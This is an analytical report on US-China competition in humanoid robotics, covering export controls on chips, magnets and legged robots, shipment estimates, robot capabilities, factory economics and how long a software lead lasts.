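Chinese robotics companies depend on Nvidia for the computer inside the robot and for the software they use to train it. MERICS reports that UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first buyers of Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer. Galbot used Nvidia's Isaac Sim to create simulated data for robot hands, and Unitree trains complex movements in Isaac Lab, a related program for learning by trial and error. In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented 14 robotics companies as users of Nvidia's Cosmos world models, and six of them were Chinese.

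A cut-off of Jetson modules would hurt less than this list suggests, because companies could stockpile them. China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At that rate, equipping a year's output with Thor computers, at about $3,500 per robot, would cost around $160 million, or roughly 1% of what Chinese embodied AI companies raised in the same six months. Companies with a year's stockpile could use that time to adapt their robots to Chinese chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) points out that they would have to revise software, optimise their models again and repeat their tests, and might still end up with lower performance. Robots with stockpiled 2026 computers would also fall behind if larger onboard models became important.

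The US government would find the training software harder to withdraw. Nvidia publishes the code of Isaac Lab, so Chinese companies already have copies, and there are free alternatives such as MuJoCo, a simulator that Google DeepMind maintains. Chinese companies would lose updates and technical help, and they would still need graphics chips to run thousands of simulated robots at once. Nvidia's programs run only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's strongest advantage is therefore that its chips and software already work together, which saves a young company months of engineering.

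### China's magnet licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry and customs agency imposed export licensing, with immediate effect, on seven rare-earth elements and products made from them. The rules, set out in Announcement No. 18 of 2025, cover magnets of neodymium, iron and boron if they contain dysprosium or terbium. Manufacturers add small amounts of these two elements so that a magnet keeps its strength when hot, as it must in a robot joint under heavy load. The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide on an application.

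Chinese magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, down 74% from a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week. Elon Musk said on an earnings call in April that the shortage was affecting production of Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. Exports recovered after trade talks and passed 6,000 tonnes in August.

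There were always enough magnets for robots. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets, China's exports in May alone would have been enough for about 400,000 humanoids, although many of those magnets were of types that needed no licence. Musk's difficulty was getting permission for a particular use. Licensing lets Beijing supply a carmaker while delaying a robot company, and relax or tighten approvals during negotiations without changing the law.

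Rare-earth magnets are the best-tested chokepoint in robotics, because when supply was cut, factories stopped and buyers couldn't replace it within weeks. Cutting off supply also encourages customers to find other suppliers. The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials followed in July 2025, and the company then planned to raise its American magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant starting up in 2028. Lynas, an Australian company, began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025.

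Japan's experience suggests that the shift will be slow. During a dispute over islands in 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan then took more than a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. It invested in Lynas, built up stocks and designed motors that used less of the scarce elements. Robot makers could do some of this too, but a motor with weaker magnets has to be larger or run cooler to give the same force, and extra weight in an arm or leg makes the whole robot harder to move.

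### Whether American chip controls reach robots

American controls aim mainly at chips for data centres. Under an October 2023 Commerce Department rule, a chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. A chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt from the main control if it is not designed or marketed for data centres.

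Jetson Thor performs about 1,035 trillion four-bit operations a second, not counting the shortcuts that double Nvidia's advertised figure. It therefore scores about 4,140, 14% below the limit. A somewhat faster successor would exceed the limit unless Washington changed the rule. MERICS also notes that these chips have attracted less attention because they have relatively low memory bandwidth and can't connect to other chips, which makes them poor substitutes for the hardware that trains large models.

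That may change. EconoTimes reported on 30 November 2026 that American officials were considering controls on Jetson processors but had not decided which models to cover, if any. The article names no source. It mentions Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin, which are much weaker than Thor, so a control that covered them would need either a far lower speed limit or a different test, such as whether the buyer makes robots. Nvidia had widened the range in July with more Thor-based modules for robots and other machines (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia unveils Thor-based modules for robots and edge AI*).

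The Commerce Department tightened controls on data-centre chips in the same month as the Jetson report. On 16 November it announced rules to close what officials call the remote access loophole, according to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026). Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips had been using them through data centres in other countries, many in Southeast Asia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also describes the change as an extension of the existing ban on physical sales. White House officials had discussed further export controls with congressional staff in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

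Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that rental prices for AI chips in Asia had fallen by early December, and links the fall to a wider American effort to shut down smuggling routes to China. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers had been renting many of those chips and had to stop. But a few weeks of prices can't show how much Chinese developers lost or whether they found other ways to get computing power.

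The new rules target the training of advanced AI models, but most robot models are small enough to train in China on weaker chips. Companies that train large world models or generate huge amounts of simulated data are more exposed. Tighter controls could also slow the development of Chinese open models that other robot developers build on. The chip controls therefore affect Chinese robotics mostly through the largest models, and they have not yet cut off the supply of onboard computers for robots.

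### America's ban on foreign-made mobile robots

In July 2026, the United States restricted imports of robots themselves. The Federal Communications Commission added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security (FCC, 2026). Almost anything with a radio link needs the regulator's authorisation before a company can sell it in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The measure applies whatever the producer's nationality, so it bars new German and Japanese humanoids as well as Chinese ones.

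According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the list covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), move about and work at a distance from their operator. That includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse carts, delivery robots and heavier household cleaning robots, but not fixed industrial arms, drones or road vehicles. Models that already had authorisation may stay on sale. A waiver lets their makers send software fixes until at least 2029, but it doesn't cover hardware changes. Companies can ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) to approve a new foreign model, but must apply by 1 January 2028.

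The definition of "foreign-produced" is the most important detail for the supply chain. A robot avoids the label if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs, or 75% from 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count as American. If an American company assembles a humanoid from $30,000 of parts and $12,000 of those come from abroad, the domestic share is 60%, so the regulator would treat the robot as foreign.

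The company could pass the test by buying more expensive American parts, because the test measures cost. Replacing $4,000 of imported actuators with American ones costing $10,000 would raise the domestic share to 78%. The company may also be able to keep using Chinese magnets. The definition comes from the Buy American rules, which are generally based on where each component was made, not where its own parts came from. An actuator built in Ohio with Chinese magnets would therefore help a robot qualify. The ban protects American assembly and may create customers for American actuators, but it leaves the dependence on magnets in place.

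The US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots has done little damage to China so far. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar expects no material slowdown in Chinese firms' humanoid development, because they have a large home market and can export elsewhere (Associated Press interview in ABC News, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). Chinese firms accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids that year, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most.

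American developers depended on Chinese robot bodies more than Chinese makers depended on American buyers. Nvidia had announced a reference humanoid built on a Unitree body the month before, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia warned that the ban could affect such partnerships. Researchers can keep using models that are already authorised, so the ban will affect them more as those models age. It is too soon to tell whether American companies will fill the gap. The first conditional approvals should show whether the Pentagon intends to admit robots from allied countries while keeping Chinese ones out.

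### The tariff investigation and the machines behind the parts

The United States has not put new national-security tariffs on robots. The Commerce Department investigated imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed the resulting proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026). It orders 180 days of negotiations with trading partners, after which tariffs remain possible (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*).

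The investigators found that American factories can't produce enough robots and industrial equipment to meet domestic demand, Yam News reports. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts company Novanta, told reporters he was particularly worried about the lack of American-made sensors, actuators and precision gears. A tariff on those parts would also have raised costs for the American robot makers that the government wants to help. This was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after such an investigation, so the decision may reflect a wider trade strategy as well as dependence on robot parts.

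America's shortage extends to the machines that make the parts. In *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, Sun (2026) calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American output would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace those imports. The gaps are worst in precision equipment. Sun found no confirmed American company that builds, in volume, grinders for the small gears used throughout robot reducers.

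China has the same weakness because it relies on Japanese machines to make RV reducers. This helps explain Japan's A in the ranking, even though Japan makes few humanoids. A Japanese ban on exporting precision gear and grinding machines would probably slow the growth of Chinese production more than an American ban on exporting Jetson modules would. Japan has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023 but has not tried this with robot parts. If it did, Japanese firms would lose some of their largest customers, and China could retaliate by restricting magnet exports.

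### China's licences for robots and know-how

China has recently moved from controlling raw materials to controlling technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, including some in biomedicine and solar power. *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software* (Faisal, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to keep advanced know-how at home. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. They would also exempt technology that developers have already made public, so foreign robot makers could still use the Chinese open models already available. The list is still a draft, and its final scope is unknown.

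In November, Chinese regulators also blocked the Chinese part of the sale of ABB's robotics business to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Faisal reports that the regulators were concerned about sensitive robotics data leaving the country. China has influence over this deal between a Swiss seller and a Japanese buyer because ABB has an important business in China.

The first control written specifically for robots came on 30 November. Under Announcement No. 63 of 2026, exporters will need a licence from 29 December for a robot with legs if it meets any one of these conditions:

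| Condition | Legged robot | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | Same |
| Works reliably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Highest obstacle climbed | 30 cm | 80 cm |

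Large robot dogs exceed these limits. Unitree advertises a top speed of more than 6 metres a second, or about 22 kilometres an hour, for its industrial B2 model, and that speed alone is enough to put it over the limits. Light civilian robots should fall below them, according to East Money, a Chinese financial news site. One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled machine, so exporters don't need a hardware licence for an ordinary humanoid.

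The announcement also covers joints specially designed for controlled robots if they produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A 2-kilogram joint that produces 220 newton-metres exceeds both limits. A 2.5-kilogram joint with the same torque produces 88 newton-metres per kilogram, so it needs no licence. Joints designed only for humanoids are exempt whatever their performance.

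The rules on software and technology are broader because they apply to products specially designed for any legged robot, including humanoids. The four types of software are operating systems, simulators, platforms that divide computing between the robot and the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The ten areas of technology include dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors, task planning and the coordination of several robots. The only stated exemption is for motion-control technology used in basic research. Unlike the October draft, the announcement does not mention open-source software.

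According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a Chinese ministry spokesperson said the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that Unitree's shares still fell by as much as 9.2%. Customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declared specifications, even when the exporter says the robot falls just below the limits.

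Foreign buyers can replace a Chinese robot dog more easily than a Chinese magnet. Boston Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics sell four-legged robots for industrial inspection, usually at higher prices than Chinese companies charge. The FCC had already barred new Chinese models in the United States, so the Chinese hardware rules make little further difference to buyers there. Buyers in Europe and Asia have more to lose if approvals are slow.

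The software rules could matter more, depending on how officials apply them. A humanoid can't work without an operating system, and it is unclear from the announcement whether exporters need a software licence to ship one inside an exempt robot. If they do, the exemption will be worth much less than it seems. Chinese companies with laboratories abroad, and foreign companies with engineers in China, may also need permission to send training software or designs across the border. The rules had not taken effect by early December, so there were no refusals or delays from which to judge how strictly Beijing will apply them.

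## What today's robots can do and what they cost

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots. Whether that is already an advantage depends on what the robots can do, who buys them and how their price compares with the wages they could save.

### How many humanoids companies make

Estimates of how many humanoids companies have shipped differ widely. TechNode (2026) and the Associated Press report counts by the research firm Omdia. IDC (2026) and Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, publish their own. The trade site CNMRA reports a Chinese industry alliance's 2025 count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026.

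| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,000, later 15,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Industry alliance (Chinese firms only) | 20,000 | 30,000 |

Part of the spread probably arises because groups define a humanoid differently. The Chinese company UBTech, for instance, counts a robot as full-size only if it is over 160 centimetres tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. Unitree's popular G1, at about 130 centimetres, is too short to count as full-size under that definition.

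Estimates for individual companies differ just as much. The alliance credits the Shenzhen company Leju with over 2,000 robots in 2025, but Counterpoint's estimate of about 5% of the market, reported by Robotics and Automation News, implies about 800. Counterpoint also puts Tesla's share at nearly 5%, while Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred robots at most. Counterpoint counts installations, which may include robots that Tesla uses in its own plants.

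China's share also depends on which world total is used. MERICS puts Chinese output in 2025 at 12,800 robots, which is 85% of Omdia's later total of 15,000 and 90% of a total of about 14,200. The two shares analysts usually quote could therefore be based on the same estimate of Chinese output.

Other published figures for China's share seem to measure different things. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) puts China at 77.9% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives 95% from the same IDC data. The lower figure is probably the share of robots that customers in China received, and the higher one the share that Chinese companies made. Inside Logistics describes a report that found a similar gap in 2025, when China had over 90% of production but only about 75% of deployments.

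AgiBot and Unitree have shipped the most humanoid robots by every count. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, together about three-quarters of the world total. The next largest were Galbot, UBTech and Leju, with roughly 1,100, 1,000 and 650 respectively. Companies shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Top 16,000 in 3Q26* (2026).

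The Chinese government expects the country's factories to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Forecasts of worldwide shipments are far lower, at just over 50,000 from Counterpoint and about 60,000 from Smart Analytics Global, according to GDN Online. China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) quotes Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, who said in October that production had passed 40,000 "by the end of June". Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* treats the 40,000 as output in the first half alone. But it also puts 2025 output at about 20,000, so if Wei meant a running total that included 2025, first-half output was only about 20,000. That would fit most of the shipment counts better, but Chinese factories would then have to make about 80,000 robots in the second half to reach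 100,000.

Industrial robots still far outnumber humanoids. China made 773,074 industrial robots in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, or between 39 and 60 for every humanoid. MERICS's lower figure of 556,000 comes from an article published in August 2025, before the year ended. The bureau's total is more than twice the number of robots that Chinese factories installed that year. Exports may explain some of the difference, but the bureau probably counts more kinds of machine than the International Federation of Robotics does.

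### Who buys humanoids

Most humanoids aren't used to replace factory or warehouse workers. IDC found that over 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, performances, data collection and research made up just over 60% of shipments, and service and guide work about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, about 4,000 robots in total.

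That is more than three times the roughly 1,150 robots that the training-centre manager Zhu Kai estimates can do practical tasks on a production line. Both estimates could be right if many of the robots factories have bought are still on trial. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures unless "commercial" includes paid dance performances.

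Some sales are also weak evidence of demand. The technology analyst Paul Triolo visited Chinese robot makers in March and describes the trip in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment*. Some companies had sold dozens or hundreds of humanoids to research organisations, including government-backed laboratories that collect training data. Others had sold them to factories that their own investors owned or ran. An investor has reasons to buy the company's robots even if they save no money.

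There is some industrial demand as well. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson. UBTech had planned to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S factory humanoids in 2026, but raised that target to 5,000. Still, DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public spaces accounted for most of the market's growth in the third quarter.

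Foreign customers bought about 30% of Chinese humanoids in 2025, by the industry alliance's estimate, and North America took 30% of those exports. North America's share was about 1,800 robots, probably more than Tesla and Figure shipped combined. The American ban on new foreign models therefore affects the largest export market Chinese companies had, although that market is still small compared with their home market.

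### What robots can do on their own

Shipments don't show whether a robot can do a job unaided. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks using a five-level scale. They excluded machines that follow a script or a remote operator, and based each task's rating on the best robot of any shape.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
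|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and it pays | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job for real, in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting people inside buildings |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
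| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do best at warehouse picking because the task is simple and a company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which is also not a humanoid, unloads heavy boxes from containers and costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time.

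Package sorting rates two levels lower. In an uncut one-hour video, a humanoid robot from the company Figure turned packages to expose their barcodes and moved them between conveyor belts. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot worked at about a quarter of a person's speed.

How hard it is for a robot to plug in a cable depends largely on whether it can reach the socket. One robot had plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each, but no robot had tried to wire up a whole PC, where the cables bend and the case blocks the view. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, the same kind of job as in the Chinese ministries' example. CATL's connectors are attached to flexible cables, which makes the job harder, but the sockets are in the open and easier to reach than those inside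 a PC.

Robots' results varied by household chore, and none had cleaned a whole kitchen. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots from Dyna Robotics, another American company, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a much worse average from Stanford's AI Index, with robots failing about 88% of household tasks. Both assessments can be true, since robots can fold towels well and still fail at most chores.

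Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks that were not in its training. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. For example, a Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. A factory that needs only one movement can buy an ordinary machine that does it faster, but a home robot has to cope with new pans and rearranged furniture.

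Physical Intelligence's robots have been able to apply some of what they learned in training to new settings. They folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms that were not in the training data, though they often failed on the first try.

Physical Intelligence's robots also did several tasks that the designer of a "robot Olympics" had expected to be out of reach. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that they inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though he had assumed both tasks would require a sense of force. Their average success rate across the Olympic tasks was about 52%, so they were not dependable.

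### What has improved since February

The best results since then, from both countries, mainly show robots learning new tasks with less training. Generalist's robots needed only about an hour of robot data per task to reach a 99% success rate on three tasks, and Xiaomi's succeeded 75% of the time in unfamiliar places. Robots from Google and a team that included Galbot have done delicate work, such as tying knots and plugging in a charger.

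Many factories would accept an hour of training per product, so Generalist's result makes transfer a smaller obstacle there. Transfer remains a large obstacle in homes, where few people would keep a robot that failed at a quarter of its chores. The charger result is encouraging for cable work, but ten trials with one plug don't show that a robot could wire up a PC.

The companies chose different tasks, so these results can't settle which country is ahead. But they show that a company can build very capable robot models without shipping many robots. Google doesn't sell humanoids, and Generalist collected its main dataset from people wearing cheap devices. AgiBot and Unitree have shipped most of the world's humanoids, but they don't yet have a clear lead in what their robots can do.

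### When a humanoid pays for itself

The most a factory should pay for a humanoid, ignoring running costs, is

P = w × e × s × T

where w is the yearly cost of a worker, e is the robot's hourly output as a share of the worker's, s is the number of eight-hour shifts it works each day, and T is the number of years in which the factory wants its money back.

The Chinese broker Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, assumes that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and that a robot should pay for itself in two years. On those assumptions, a robot that matched one worker on one shift would be worth 160,000 yuan (about $23,000). Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average.

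UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. At that efficiency, the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan, and a second shift brings it back to 160,000. According to LINE Today, Tan Min, UBTech's chief brand officer, put the robots' output at 30 to 40% of a worker's in late 2025 but expected it to reach about 80% by early 2027.

| Output compared with a worker | One shift | Two shifts | 20 hours a day |
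|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 56,000 yuan | 112,000 yuan | 140,000 yuan |
| 50% | 80,000 yuan | 160,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| 80% | 128,000 yuan | 256,000 yuan | 320,000 yuan |
| 100% | 160,000 yuan | 320,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |

Even if UBTech reaches 80% and its customers run the robots 20 hours a day, the break-even price will barely reach the bottom of the current range. UBTech's own robots cost more. It earned 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, about 760,000 yuan each, though that revenue may include software and services.

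Speed still matters a great deal in factories, though Rivière and Denain consider it a secondary problem, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a quarter of a person's speed does only five hours' worth of human work. At Chinese wages, the robot would be worth 100,000 yuan.

Supervision further lowers the most a factory could pay for a robot. If one worker watches ten robots, each robot costs an extra 8,000 yuan a year per shift. For a half-speed robot on two shifts, the limit drops from 160,000 to 128,000 yuan. A factory willing to wait four years to recover its money could pay twice as much, as long as the robot lasted and a better model didn't replace it first.

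American wages change the result. At a wage of $60,000 a year, a half-speed robot on a single shift is worth $60,000 over two years, which is within the Chinese price range of about $43,000 to $72,000. But the United States has barred new foreign models, and without Chinese suppliers the parts for a humanoid like Tesla's Optimus would cost about $131,000, more than twice the $60,000 break-even price.

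Some Chinese humanoids are already cheap. The Shenzhen company EngineAI sells an entry-level model for 88,000 yuan, and Unitree's G1 costs about $13,500. Either could pay for itself within about two years if it did half a worker's job. But their limited ability is a bigger obstacle than their price. EngineAI aims its small model at education and light duties, and small robots lack the reach and strength for many factory jobs.

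### Overcapacity and learning

China has over 140 humanoid makers, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The five largest accounted for 86% of world shipments in the first half of 2026. If all the remaining shipments had come from the other Chinese makers, they would have averaged only about 23 robots each.

An official at China's state planning agency has warned that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. MERICS says companies are fighting a price war and spending their cash quickly in an industry that isn't ready for large-scale sales. EngineAI, for example, planned to make about 5,000 robots a year even though a single production line could make more than 10,000. If China produces 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and customers buy only 50,000 to 60,000, tens of thousands will go unsold.

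The largest companies' accounts show little sign of a price war so far. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. Its revenue per robot shipped was slightly over 200,000 yuan in both periods, although AgiBot has other income and may have changed its mix of models. Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Any price pressure probably hurts smaller companies more.

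Supporters of rapid expansion reply that building many robots early makes later ones cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Suppose a humanoid costs 400,000 yuan after companies have made 40,000 of them, and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, roughly as it has for batteries. The cost would reach 160,000 yuan after about four doublings, or around 700,000 robots. If it fell by only 10% each time, that would take nearly nine doublings, or about 17 million robots. The case for building many now depends heavily on a guess about this rate, which is unknown for humanoids.

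Robots that dance or greet visitors can still help companies make cheaper joints and find out which parts wear out. They do much less to help robots learn to handle cables or unfamiliar products. Robot companies that fail may leave behind trained engineers and suppliers with spare machinery, as happened with electric cars, so the country can gain even when investors lose money. But a glut could also leave the surviving companies with too little profit to pay for the research that would make their robots useful in factories.

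## Whether a software lead can be turned into industrial and military strength

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, but few of those robots do useful work. If an American company found out how to make humanoids useful, it would need factories and suppliers before Chinese companies learned the same method and put it into robots they already make. The outcome would depend on how long the software lead lasted and how long the factories took to build.

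### How long a software lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. For each open model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a robot maker that wants to download its language model currently does better with a Chinese one.

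The lag rises and falls with each release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on benchmarks with secret questions, probably because some developers train their models to do well on the public ones.

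All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies haven't released. They may also be poor measures of robotics ability, since GPT-6 Astra controls robots far better than its predecessor even though their general scores are almost the same.

When open models lag three months behind those of the leading companies, the companies have exclusive use of each new ability for three months. Their overall lead can last longer because they keep releasing better models, which leaves open ones in what the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". Three months of exclusive use may be worth a great deal in hacking, where an attacker can act at once. It is worth much less in robotics if the owner of the ability spends that time waiting for a factory.

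The gap could also close. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Few trends in AI have stayed that steady, though, and a single strong closed model could reopen the gap.

### How robot software spreads

Robot developers give away much of their software. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024 and published its parameters about three months later. Nvidia published GR00T N1 at launch.

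Rivals can also pay to use a closed model, as Galbot did with Astra, and record its outputs. A company could have a frontier model steer a robot arm through thousands of tasks, keep the successful attempts and train its own small model on them. Developers' terms of use usually forbid such copying, but developers may find it hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

If a robot carries its own model, a rival could also buy the robot and extract the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Encryption makes extraction harder, but the rival can take as long as it likes. The owner of a frontier model can reduce this risk by keeping the model in a guarded data centre.

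Engineers who change jobs take methods with them but can't easily take half a million hours of recordings. A stolen model may also work badly on a robot with different hands. Robot software could therefore stay exclusive for longer than language models do, perhaps for six months to a year. That is a guess, because nobody has measured the lag for robot models as Raschka did for language models.

### How long the plants take

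| Plant | Start | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, magnets, Texas | Construction, April 2022 | Trial magnets, January 2025 | 33 months |
| eVAC, magnets, South Carolina | Construction, early 2024 | Late 2025 | Under 2 years |
| ABB, industrial robots, Shanghai | Construction, September 2019 | December 2022 | 39 months |
| Hyundai, robots, United States | Announcement, August 2025 | 2028 (planned) | Over 2 years |
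| Tesla, cars, Shanghai | Construction, January 2019 | December 2019 | Under 1 year |

Tesla built its Shanghai factory the fastest, even though it is much larger and more complicated than a humanoid maker needs. Tesla had strong support from the city government and many suppliers nearby. ABB's factory, also in Shanghai, took more than three times as long, partly because of the pandemic.

Final assembly of humanoids is light work that can be done in an existing building, so it probably isn't the slowest step. In March 2025, Figure announced a line with an initial capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year, many times what it shipped that year. Making the parts takes longer, though there is little public record of how long a large actuator plant takes to set up in the United States, because hardly anyone has built one for humanoids. Hyundai plans to have its parts company, Mobis, supply actuators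 for Boston Dynamics' robots. A new entrant would have to order precision grinders, train people to use them and then test the gears for months to see whether they last. Two to three years seems a reasonable estimate for setting up such a plant.

If a software lead lasts a year at most and plants for robot parts take two to three years to build, a country that starts building after the software works will lose the lead before its plants open. It can avoid this by building earlier, but it would then be building without knowing whether anyone will want the robots. Private investors often refuse to take that risk, which is the main argument for having the government share it.

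### What Washington has tried

The Pentagon has shared that risk for magnets. In a July 2025 deal, it guaranteed MP Materials a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient. The market price was then about $60, and at that price the government would pay MP the $50 difference on each kilogram, or $150 million a year on 3,000 tonnes. The Pentagon also bought $400 million of MP's preferred stock and promised to buy magnets from a new plant for ten years.

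The guarantee protects MP if Chinese producers cut their prices to drive it out of business, but it doesn't make the plant much quicker to build. Production should begin in 2028, about three years after the deal. MP's planned capacity of 10,000 tonnes would then be enough for over three million humanoids at 3 kilograms each, though cars and weapons will take most of it.

The US government has considered extending price floors to other minerals. Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026) describes an order for talks with other countries on the subject. A price floor for whole robots would be hard to design because one humanoid may be far more useful than another at the same price, whereas a kilogram of metal is much the same whoever makes it. A price floor could work better for actuators, which buyers can specify by torque, weight and hours of life.

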